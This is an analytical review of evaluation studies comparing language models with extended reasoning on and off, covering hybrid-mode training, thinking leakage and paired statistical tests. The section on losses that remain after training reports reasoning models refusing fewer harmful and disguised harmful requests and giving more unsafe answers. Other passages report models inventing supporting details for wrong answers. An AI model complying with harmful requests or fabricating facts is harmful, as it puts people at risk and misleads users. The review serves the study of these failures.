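Researchers varied the reasoning limit of one of the reasoning models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens while keeping its weights fixed. With more reasoning, the model was more accurate on answerable questions. It declined unanswerable questions no more often on one dataset and less often on another. The researchers forced a final answer when the model reached the limit, which may itself have made it less likely to decline. Varying the effort level of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

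When Kirichenko and colleagues judged the traces as well as the final answers, they found more expressions of uncertainty, because the traces often contained doubts that the definite final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. So the models may fail partly because they don't act on correct doubts when they answer. A system prompt describing when to decline helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

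### More effort, more attempts

On factual questions, more reasoning can change how often a model tries to answer without changing how much it knows. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models with different amounts of reasoning and no search tools. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Accuracy didn't rise consistently in most models, but the share of questions answered wrongly often changed a lot. These are the changes on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, between the least and most reasoning.

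| Model | Change in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | about +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | about +12 |
| GPT-5 | about +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

Nearly all of these changes, both gains and losses, came from whether the model chose to answer or decline. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at lower effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined the question 93.1% of the time and answered correctly the rest of the time.

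In one GPT-OSS-20B trace, a guess that someone received an honour "maybe in 2005" became "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after the model invented supporting details. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also cite as evidence that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through low-effort traces but only 17.2% of the way through high-effort ones. That comparison is misleading because the high-effort traces had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer appeared after about three times as many tokens as in the low-effort traces.

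They also argue mathematically that reasoning can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that the trained model doesn't already contain. But a direct answer may leave out much of the information the model does contain, so reasoning might still help it recall a stored fact.

### Opposite results from the same model

On a different test, GPT-OSS-20B improved with more reasoning effort. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", so any information a model gave about them was made up. GPT-OSS-20B made things up less often at medium effort than at low effort in all eight combinations of question type and subject. When asked what an invented term means, for example, it made something up 54.8% of the time at low effort and 41.0% at medium.

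The model behaved differently at low effort in the two tests. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B to decline when unsure, so it declined many questions at low effort that could become wrong answers. Jung and Gonen gave no such instruction, and the model already answered most questions about their invented terms at low effort, except when asked directly whether the term existed. Jung and Gonen also counted only finished answers, and many traces at medium effort ran out of tokens. If the unfinished traces would mostly have led to invented answers, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

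Newer models also give mixed results. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about long records of command-line sessions, including 104 meant to test whether a model recognises the limits of the evidence. The table gives percent accuracy at different effort levels.

| Model and questions | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all questions | 86.4 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
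| GPT-5.5, limits of evidence | 80.8 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | 79.2 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, limits of evidence | 58.7 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 61.5 | 64.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly interferes with declining to answer in GPT-5.5. The evidence for this is weak, because the score fell by only three or four questions at low and medium effort and was best at high effort. The questions also test more than declining. In both examples that the paper prints from this category, the correct response is that the record contradicts a claim, which is a definite answer. The better-supported finding is that GPT-5.5's large overall gain from reasoning didn't carry over to these questions.

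### What a wrong answer costs

Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *w* points and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

*w* / (1 + *w*)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, a guess is worth making only if its chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 4 points, only if that chance is above 80%.

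Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that grading without a penalty encourages models to attempt every question. Its factual test therefore subtracts wrong answers from right ones. On that test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. These figures imply net scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, so Haiku scored higher with less than half of GPT-5's accuracy.

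A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model can identify the questions it would get wrong, either, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining almost everything. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 67% at its maximum effort level and 66% at the level below. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). To find out whether reasoning makes such models guess more, an evaluator would have to count right, wrong and declined answers separately at each effort level.

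## How training shapes the two modes

A delta compares two behaviours that a developer has trained into a model, so it reflects how well the developer trained each one as well as the effect of the trace. A model may score lower with reasoning on because the trace misleads it, because the developer trained that mode mostly on mathematics, or because its direct mode is unusually good. Researchers can't separate these explanations by turning reasoning on and off in a finished model, so they have trained their own models or changed the internal activations of existing ones.

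### Teaching one model two ways to answer

Qwen3 is a well-documented example. After the initial training on a large body of text, its largest models went through four more stages:

1. Fine-tuning on long worked traces taught the model to write them.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning that reached correct answers.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without traces taught it both modes. Qwen calls this stage "thinking mode fusion".
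4. More reinforcement learning improved instruction following, tool use and other general skills in both modes.

In the third stage, the examples without reasoning contained an empty block followed by a short answer. The chat template inserts the same empty block when a user switches reasoning off.

Only Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter model learned the two modes this way. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller models learned them by imitating the large ones. This could be one reason the 32B model did not follow the size trend in Senthil Kumar's IFEval results, since the other four models in that study learned the modes by imitation.

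Adding the direct mode made the reasoning mode worse at some tasks. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that scores with reasoning on fell on hard mathematics and programming tests during the last two stages of training. The Qwen team suspected that the broader training had weakened specialised skills, and accepted the lower scores in return for versatility.

Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar loss when they varied the mixture. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on 1,500 long traces for olympiad-level problems and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions to school problems. Accuracy with reasoning on fell as the number of short solutions grew. Alternating the two kinds of example gave the best average results in both modes. But the short solutions were all for easier problems, so the experiment can't show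 whether accuracy fell because those examples lacked reasoning traces or because the problems were easy.

The two modes also have different training goals. A former member of the Qwen team explains in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that developers typically reward a direct mode for brevity, speed and following format rules, and a reasoning mode for exploring alternatives and solving hard problems correctly. That difference alone could produce the pattern Senthil Kumar found, in which reasoning improved planning but reduced adherence to exact forms. The direct mode might follow exact forms better simply because it was trained more on them.

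### Why Qwen split the modes

Qwen3 came out with both modes in April 2025. On 21 July, Alibaba announced that it would drop the hybrid design and train separate models to get the best quality, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. The first of these, an update of the 235-billion-parameter model, had no reasoning mode. By the end of the month, Alibaba had also released a pair of 30-billion-parameter models, one for each mode. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) called this split a reversal of the April approach.

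The former team member's essay gives two reasons. The goals of the two modes conflict, so a poorly chosen mixture makes the reasoning bloated and the direct answers less reliable. Many business customers also wanted cheap, predictable direct answers for large batches of routine work, and had little need to switch between modes.

The new direct model did much better on at least one outside test. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) ranked it first overall, whereas the original 235B model with reasoning off had scored below the older and smaller Qwen2.5-72B. Separating the two modes may explain only part of the gain, because the team was also improving its training data at the time.

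Other developers moved towards hybrids in the same year, including Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek with V3.1. Later Qwen models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, have both modes again, so the 2025 split doesn't prove that one model can't do both well.

### One base model trained three ways

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured the drawbacks of combining the modes. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 mathematics examples each: one on reasoning traces only, one on direct solutions only, and a hybrid on five traces for every four direct solutions.

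| Version and mode | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 86.7% | 4,341 | 33.3% | 12,325 |
| Hybrid, reasoning on | 86.1% | 4,539 | 29.3% | 12,615 |
| Hybrid, reasoning off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 5.0% | 854 |
| Direct solutions only | 53.1% | 430 | 2.3% | 583 |

With reasoning on, the hybrid model nearly matched the model trained only on reasoning traces, although it was trained on only slightly more than half as many traces. With reasoning off, it beat the direct-only model by 24 points on MATH-500, but its answers were seven times as long. It was still reasoning in these visible answers, which were full of words such as "wait" and "hmm" that the direct-only model never used.

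This thinking leakage reduces the apparent benefit of reasoning. Switching reasoning on in the hybrid adds 8.7 points on MATH-500, while the gap between the two single-mode models is 33.6 points.

Leakage depends heavily on how a model is trained. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained on 80,000 mixed examples wrote only 1,086 tokens per direct answer on MATH-500 and scored 63.2%. Wang and colleagues found that leakage fell with more training data, a larger share of direct examples, and different questions for the two modes. Teaching reasoning first and adding the direct mode later, as Qwen did, also helped. With 20,000 examples, this order cut the average direct answer on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870.

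Leakage also occurs in released models, though its extent depends on the definition. An automated judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the direct answers from three Qwen3 models. But Wang and colleagues' example prompt includes the instruction to "reason step by step", and an ordinary worked solution would count as reasoning under the judge's definition. Signs of self-checking were much rarer in direct answers. Across all its MATH-500 answers, Qwen3-8B used words like "wait" 646 times with reasoning off and 83,703 times with it on.

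In a follow-up, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), the same group gave each mode its own copy of part of every layer but kept the attention components shared. On AIME 2024, this cut a Qwen3-4B model's average direct answer from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and raised the accuracy of those answers from 35.3% to 44.7%. Accuracy with reasoning on stayed at about 60%. The two modes had apparently been interfering with each other in the parts that were duplicated.

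### Training the direct mode brings reasoning back

Developers often train the direct mode further, since good answers without a long trace take less compute. Two studies from 2026 suggest that much of the resulting improvement comes from reasoning the model could already do in its other mode.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with reasoning switched off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model with reasoning on. The trained model's direct answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and self-checking phrases became ten times as common.

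Longer answers might simply reflect a newly learned method. To test this, Zhu and colleagues found the small part of the model's activations that best separated the original model's two modes. As the trained model wrote, they replaced that part with the values the original model would have had on the same text. This removed 75% of the improvement. The experiment is more informative than Senthil Kumar's patching of IFEval answers, because here the new values differed from the ones they replaced.

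They also amplified the effect of training by multiplying the change it made to the model's weights. When they tripled this change, 51% of direct answers contained the marker that ends a reasoning block, even though the template had already closed that block. The marker typically came 91% of the way through those answers, almost exactly where it comes in normal reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the original model's 74% with reasoning on.

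The training method may cause the leakage. It compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the favoured answers resembled the model's reasoning-mode output more than the others did, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded leakage.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested three models and three training methods, again on competition mathematics. Their procedure had four steps:

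1. Average the original model's activations in one layer with reasoning on, and again with reasoning off. The difference between the averages gives a direction from direct answering towards reasoning.
2. Train the direct mode and measure how far its activations have moved in that direction.
3. Push the trained model's activations back by the same amount while it answers.
4. Compare its accuracy before and after the push.

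The share of the improvement that depends on leakage is then

(accuracy after training − accuracy after pushing back) / (accuracy after training − original accuracy)

This share ranged from 42% to 79% in the nine trained versions that improved and moved towards reasoning. Pushing the original models towards reasoning, without any training, achieved 92% to 110% of the best improvement from training.

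Pushing activations can also damage a model, and here it increased repetitive text. Two controls suggest that damage wasn't the main cause. Pushing in a random direction barely changed accuracy. In two versions that had become worse during training and moved away from reasoning, undoing that movement raised accuracy. The evidence comes from small open models and competition mathematics, where long working is especially useful, so it doesn't show how much leakage matters in conversation or translation.

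### How leakage changes a delta

If leaked reasoning adds *L* points to the score with reasoning off, then

measured delta = delta without leakage − *L*

A second result from Wang and colleagues shows how large *L* can be. They tested two training recipes on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics questions in MMLU.

| Recipe | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Tokens per direct answer | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
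| Original | 84.7% | 81.0% | 2,014 | +3.7 |
| Designed to reduce leakage | 84.7% | 60.6% | 957 | +24.1 |

Reasoning mode is equally accurate under both recipes, but its advantage over direct mode is more than six times as large under the second. Wang and colleagues describe the second recipe as preserving accuracy in both modes. It did on MATH-500, but direct mode lost 20 points on these questions.

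Reasoning that leaks into direct answers can hide the losses from extended reasoning as well as the gains. If a reasoning trace makes a model worse at some subtask, leaked reasoning may make the direct answer worse too, and the two scores will be closer than they should be. Tasks that require an exact format are a likely exception. Leaked reasoning can push a visible answer over a word limit, which lowers the score with reasoning off and makes turning it on look more helpful.

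Comparing separately trained models doesn't avoid the problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has no reasoning mode, but it writes an average of 9,932 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and scores 63.3%. The hybrid Qwen3-4B scores 68.0% with reasoning on and 23.3% with it off. Reasoning therefore appears to add 4.7 points when the hybrid is compared with the Instruct model, and 44.7 points when the hybrid's own two modes are compared.

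In some commercial models, the lowest setting doesn't turn reasoning off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash at its "minimal" level as the direct condition, but noted that the model still reasons a little at that level.

A customer deciding whether to pay for reasoning needs the measured difference between the two modes, even if the model still does some reasoning with the switch off, because that is what switching it on will change. To study how reasoning affects an ability, a researcher also needs to know how much the model reasoned in each mode.

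### Losses that remain when the trace is gone

Training a chat model to reason can weaken its other abilities. Narrow training on mathematics had this effect in MathIF and *Scale or Reason?*. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with the chat models they were built from and reported large declines in helpfulness and harmlessness. It also tested the reasoning models without a reasoning trace, by inserting the end-of-trace marker right after the question, so that the effect of the training can be separated from the effect of the trace.

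The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts that passed and the percentage of harmful requests refused on StrongReject, a safety test.

| Test and reasoning model | Original chat model | Reasoning model, trace skipped | Reasoning model, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, s1.1-32B | 77.3 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| IFEval, OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| IFEval, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.8 | 63.2 | 76.9 |
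| Refusals, s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 64.8 | 49.4 |
| Refusals, OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 | 88.5 | 46.0 |
| Refusals, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6 | 99.2 | 89.2 |

Skipping the traces did not restore the IFEval scores, as it should have if the traces had caused the fall. In two of the three models the score fell further without the trace, so the trace was helping a model that training had made worse at following instructions. For OpenThinker-32B, training lowered the score by about 40 points and the trace raised it by about 17, for a net loss of 23.

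For refusals, by contrast, the trace does seem to do harm. Skipping it restored most of the lost refusals in OpenThinker-32B and all of them in R1-Distill-Llama-70B. On a second test, which disguises harmful requests, R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 28% with its trace and 89% without it.

The split between training and trace is approximate. Nobody had trained these models to answer after an empty trace, so the middle column may understate how well they could do with a direct mode they were trained to use. Some of the loss is also recoverable. When Zhao, Sui and colleagues replaced s1.1-32B's traces with GPT-4o's summaries of them, its score on a hard general-knowledge test rose from 43.8% to 69.6%, slightly above the original chat model's 67.1%. The model had evidently kept the knowledge, unless GPT-4o supplied it while summarising.

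A study of models with a real switch supports the finding on safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared four small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off:

| Model | Unsafe answers, off | Unsafe answers, on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase was statistically significant in the three smallest models and just short of significant in the largest. These changes are much smaller than the collapse in some of the models that Zhao, Sui and colleagues tested, which fits the idea that careful training of both modes prevents most of the damage.

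### Medical questions

Reasoning training doesn't usually make models worse. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks, and the reasoning versions usually did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. The exception was Mistral's Ministral family, whose reasoning versions did worse on almost every dataset, sometimes by a lot.

Warner and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest that the Ministral models may have lost earlier skills, had too little reasoning training, or been trained on very different data than their counterparts. Testing the same weights with and without a reasoning trace would help to rule out the trace itself as the cause, but the two versions are separate models.

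The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which have adjustable reasoning effort. Raising it improved scores on all but two of the medical datasets, so longer reasoning isn't generally bad for medical questions. The same models wrote more on questions they got wrong, which Warner and colleagues attribute to the questions' difficulty.

### Restraint in emotional conversations

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest warning about sibling comparisons in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*. They first found harm from reasoning, then withdrew the claim. They tested how models respond to people in distress, including their advice restraint, the ability to hold back advice when a person wants to be heard. Reasoning seems likely to harm this ability, since a model that works through a problem might be more inclined to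 offer a solution.

Each conversation had three turns, with GPT-5.5 playing the person seeking support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the model's restraint from 1 to 10. Three reasoning models scored far below chat models from the same developers:

| Reasoning model | Chat model | Difference in restraint |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

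Huang and colleagues initially read these gaps as evidence that reasoning hurts. They then tested 11 models that let users switch reasoning on or off, running each in both modes on about 25 matched scenarios. With reasoning on, no model showed significantly less restraint, and three showed significantly more: Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.33 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.15 and Qwen3.5-27B by 1.51. The average change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57.

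Given the interval, an average loss of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely, whereas the sibling gaps were around two points or more. Most of each gap must therefore come from other differences between the models, unless those three respond to reasoning very differently from the 11.

One such difference is that GPT-5.4 is a much later model than o3, and restraint changed sharply between OpenAI's generations. It fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, then rose by 1.71 in GPT-5.4. The choice of comparison model can even reverse the result. Across all the measures, the older reasoning model o1 scored 0.85 points above chat models from 2024, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.81 below chat models from 2026.

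GPT-5, which always reasons, showed less restraint than GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode. But reasoning doesn't necessarily explain the drop, because GPT-5 could reason and show restraint at the same time. An instruction to listen and not advise unless asked raised its restraint by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. Huang and colleagues suspect that training to be helpful had taught GPT-5 to solve problems by default, though they haven't tested that explanation.

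About 25 scenarios per model are too few to detect a small loss in any one model, and six of the 11 changes were slightly negative. Weighted equally, the eight models without a significant gain had an average change of about −0.14. The main scores also come from a single AI judge, and the panel of judges agreed only moderately with ratings by people in real support conversations. But the same judge's scores showed large gaps between sibling models, so a general inability to detect differences can't explain why the switch had so little effect.

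### Which claims of harm depend on separate models

The restraint study shows that sibling models can differ by two points even when reasoning has an effect near zero with the weights held fixed, so such a gap alone can't establish that a reasoning trace does harm. The study doesn't show that reasoning is harmless.

Several prominent claims rest on such gaps, including the largest losses on artificial grammar and film reviews, and the finding that reasoning models declined unanswerable questions less often. On film reviews, as with restraint, switching reasoning on in the same model made almost no difference. The gaps on artificial grammar and unanswerable questions may include a real effect of the trace, but their size is weak evidence of how large that effect is. Some researchers now leave such pairs out. *Trust, but Don't Verify* excluded OLMo 3.1 from its comparison of modes because the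 model's reasoning and direct versions have separate weights.

Other losses occur when reasoning is switched on in a single set of weights, so differences between models can't explain them. Qwen3 and Hunyuan become worse at meeting exact form requirements, several safety classifiers have lower recall at strict thresholds, and small Qwen3 models give more unsafe answers. These losses may still depend on what the developer trained each mode to do. A developer could test this by training both modes of a model on the same mix of tasks, including plenty of formatting practice with reasoning on, and checking whether the loss in exact form disappears.

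Comparisons between sibling models can also exaggerate the benefits of reasoning. In *Medmarks*, the medical reasoning model Baichuan-M2 had a win rate of 55.2% against other models, compared with 50.0% for the general chat model it came from. Baichuan-M2's additional training covered both medicine and reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the 5.2-point difference came from each.

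## How to read a changed profile

When the same weights are tested with extended reasoning on and off, the average score usually moves by a point or two, some subtask scores rise while others fall, and many answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Even in a clean comparison, part of this movement reflects the make-up of the test and part is chance.

### The weights can decide the sign

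When every item belongs to one subtask and counts once, the average delta is a weighted sum of the subtask deltas:

average delta = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here *d* is a subtask's delta and *w* is its share of the items. On IFEval, the Qwen3 models gained 5.3 points on planning instructions and lost 8.5 on precision. In a test made up of only those two groups, the average delta depends on the share of planning:

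| Planning share | Average delta |
|---|---|
| 20% | −5.7 |
| 50% | −1.6 |
| 62% | 0.0 |
| 80% | +2.5 |

The break-even share for planning is 8.5 / (5.3 + 8.5), or about 62%. Senthil Kumar's overall figures imply that about 20% of IFEval's instructions involve planning and about 38% involve precision, for an average loss of 1.9 points per instruction. If those two shares were swapped, the same models would show an average gain of about 0.6 points. For the Hunyuan models, which gained more on planning, the break-even share is only about a third.

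The formula doesn't work when items don't count separately toward the score. A model fails an entire IFEval prompt if it breaks one instruction, so the prompt-level score can change differently from the instruction-level score. For Hunyuan-4B, reasoning raised the prompt-level score by 3.3 points and the instruction-level score by 1.2.

Well-known indices depend on weights too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's breakdown, version 5.0 weights four categories at 25% each. In one category, the factual test AA-Omniscience contributes 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong answers when the model doesn't know. If more effort raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered the second measure by 6, the index would stay the same.

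### A paired test on Qwen3-8B

When one model answers the same items in both modes, only the items it passes in one mode and fails in the other are evidence of which mode is better. Qwen3-8B passed 406 of the 541 IFEval prompts with reasoning off and 399 with it on. It passed 28 prompts only with reasoning on and 35 only with reasoning off.

If reasoning made no overall difference, each of the 63 flips would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 28 to 35 would then occur about 45% of the time, so the net loss of seven prompts could easily be due to chance. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The split would have to reach 23 to 40, a net loss of 3.1 points, for that probability to fall below 5%.

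A range is often more useful than a yes-or-no result. With *h* items helped and *u* hurt out of *n*,

standard error of the delta = 100 × √(*h* + *u* − (*h* − *u*)²/*n*) / *n*

For Qwen3-8B the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the 95% range runs from −4.2 to +1.6. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.7 points and a much wider range.

The same test on all five Qwen3 models gives:

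| Model | Helped | Hurt | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45 | 64 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 43 | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 35 | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 29 | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25 | 37 | 16% |

No single model's average loss is convincing, but all five averages fell. Across the five models, reasoning helped 154 times and hurt 208 times. Fair coin tosses would rarely split that unevenly, but these 362 results are not independent. The models share a developer and answered the same prompts, so one awkward prompt can add several cases to the 208. A fair combined test would resample whole prompts and keep all five models' answers to each prompt together.

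### One mode can disagree with itself

The 63 flips don't prove that reasoning changed the results, because a model may give different results on two runs in the same mode. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each prompt in a quarter of the set and always gets the same result on the rest. Two runs in one mode would then disagree on 0.25 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the prompts. Qwen3-8B's flip rate between modes was 11.6%.

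An evaluator can separate the two causes by running each mode at least twice. Let *p* be the chance that an item passes with reasoning off and *q* the chance that it passes with reasoning on. Two runs with reasoning off disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs with it on disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run in each mode disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all items, the algebra reduces to

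disagreement between modes − average disagreement within a mode = average of (*p* − *q*)²

If the two modes give different results on 11.6% of items, and two runs of the same mode differ on 10.6%, the excess of one percentage point means reasoning typically changes an item's chance of passing by about 10 points. If there is no excess, reasoning did not change any item's chance of passing, however many answers flipped.

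The formula assumes random sampling, but the published IFEval runs used greedy decoding, so they can't provide this baseline. A rough substitute is to make a harmless change to the prompt, such as an extra line break, and count how many results change.

### Repeated runs that reverse the result

Repetition matters even more when the outcome is noisy. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024, first with little or no reasoning and then with reasoning set to low effort. The fixed trading rule was to buy the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest, and hold each position for five days. Each model ranked the stocks from numerical data, from news, and from news with the company names removed, which makes nine comparisons.

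The extra reasoning changed which stocks the models chose, but none of the nine comparisons showed a reliable improvement in returns after trading costs. The largest estimated gain was 6.2 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), with a 95% interval from −7.2 to +19.6. Chen and Wang call these results inconclusive rather than evidence of no effect, because an interval that wide is consistent with a large benefit or a large loss. Although the models made more than 800,000 stock predictions, the main tests use 241 daily returns because predictions made on the same day depend on the same market.

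They then compared three separate runs on 48 of the dates. For GPT-5.6 Luna, using news without company names, the effect of low effort was +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 basis points a day, so the first run alone would have shown a gain.

For DeepSeek-Flash, the same comparison gave a loss in all three runs, with an average change of −9.0 points a day (interval −16.2 to −1.8). This is the study's clearest evidence of harm, but the three runs cover the same market days, and the estimate over the full year was a gain of 1.4. Chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 1.5% of the time. The result would remain significant after correcting for three tests, but not for all nine sets of repeated runs.

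The models also differed in how much they reasoned. Judging from the token totals, GPT-5.6 Luna used about 90 reasoning tokens at low effort for each batch of 25 stocks, while DeepSeek-Flash averaged about 22,000 across its three reasoning levels. The GPT comparison therefore provides little evidence about extended reasoning.

### Many subtasks and groups chosen afterwards

An evaluator who tests enough subtasks will find a striking result by chance. If 25 independent subtasks are each tested at a 5% significance threshold and there is no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

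The Holm correction, which Chen and Wang use, keeps the chance of any false alarm below the chosen threshold. The evaluator sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the evaluator raises it to match. The three GPT-5.6 Luna comparisons over the full year had p-values of 0.253, 0.816 and 0.986, so the smallest becomes 0.759.

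These corrections can't validate a group that someone chose because its scores fell, as Senthil Kumar chose the precision group in Qwen3. Such a group has to be tested on new data, which the Hunyuan models provided for the precision group. An evaluator with only one model can split the prompts at random, form the groups using one half and measure their deltas on the other.

Once the groups are fixed, a permutation test can check whether reasoning treats them differently:

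1. Calculate the planning delta minus the precision delta.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the results from the two modes.
3. Recalculate the difference between the groups, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Count how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one.

Swapping whole prompts keeps instructions that share an answer together, so they don't pass for independent evidence.

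### Ceilings and changed prompts

*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) compared six models with and without reasoning on 100 multiple-choice questions for actuaries, specialists who calculate insurance and pension risks. Reasoning raised scores by about 3.5 points on average, at about two and a half times the cost. The changes for individual models ranged from −2 to +13 points.

The largest gain is very unlikely to be chance, even though the paper doesn't report the flips. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85 correct answers to 98. It failed only two questions with reasoning on, so reasoning hurt at most two, and the split must be 13 to 0, 14 to 1 or 15 to 2. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 in only about one test in 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss of two questions is almost no evidence that reasoning hurt it. If those were its only flips, chance would produce so uneven a split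 half the time, and any further flips would make the loss even less remarkable. The five models other than Opus gained less than two points on average.

A high starting score also limits how much reasoning can add. A model with 94 correct answers can gain at most six, while Opus 4.6 had room for 15. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) warn in *The Reasoning Tax* that this makes reasoning look inefficient on tests where models already score near the maximum, and they recommend reporting absolute accuracy next to any gain.

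*ActuBench*'s design may have widened the gap between modes. Schmidt kept the 100 of 200 questions that the 50 tested models most often got wrong. Only 11 of those models were labelled as reasoning variants, so the selection may favour questions that are hard to answer without reasoning. The prompt also told models to reply with a single letter, so with reasoning off they had no room to work through a question.

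The wording of the prompt alone can change a model's score with reasoning off. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. The justification comes too late to inform the answer, but accuracy still rose in 99 of 117 combinations of model and test. Most gains were small, though Qwen3.5-9B improved by 15 points on difficult science questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 by almost 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Some of the improvement may have come from answers being easier for the scoring program to read. A difference of a few points between the two modes therefore means little if they received different prompts, or if the evaluator tuned the prompt for only one of them.

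### Token limits and the choice of metric

A token limit can reverse a result. In Mayoral-Vilches (2026), *CTO*, a small security model called alias3-micro answered 478 questions about malware reports under several setups:

| Setup | Readable answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer, no reasoning | 248 | 9.8% |
| Free-form answer, reasoning up to 1,536 tokens | 51 | 4.2% |
| Required format, no reasoning | 478 | 20.7% |
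| Reasoning up to 1,536 tokens, then a separate request for the answer | 478 | 25.7% |

Reasoning lowers the model's score by 5.6 points in the first pair of rows and raises it by 5.0 in the second. The second pair better indicates what the model can work out. The first shows what a user would get with that limit and no second request.

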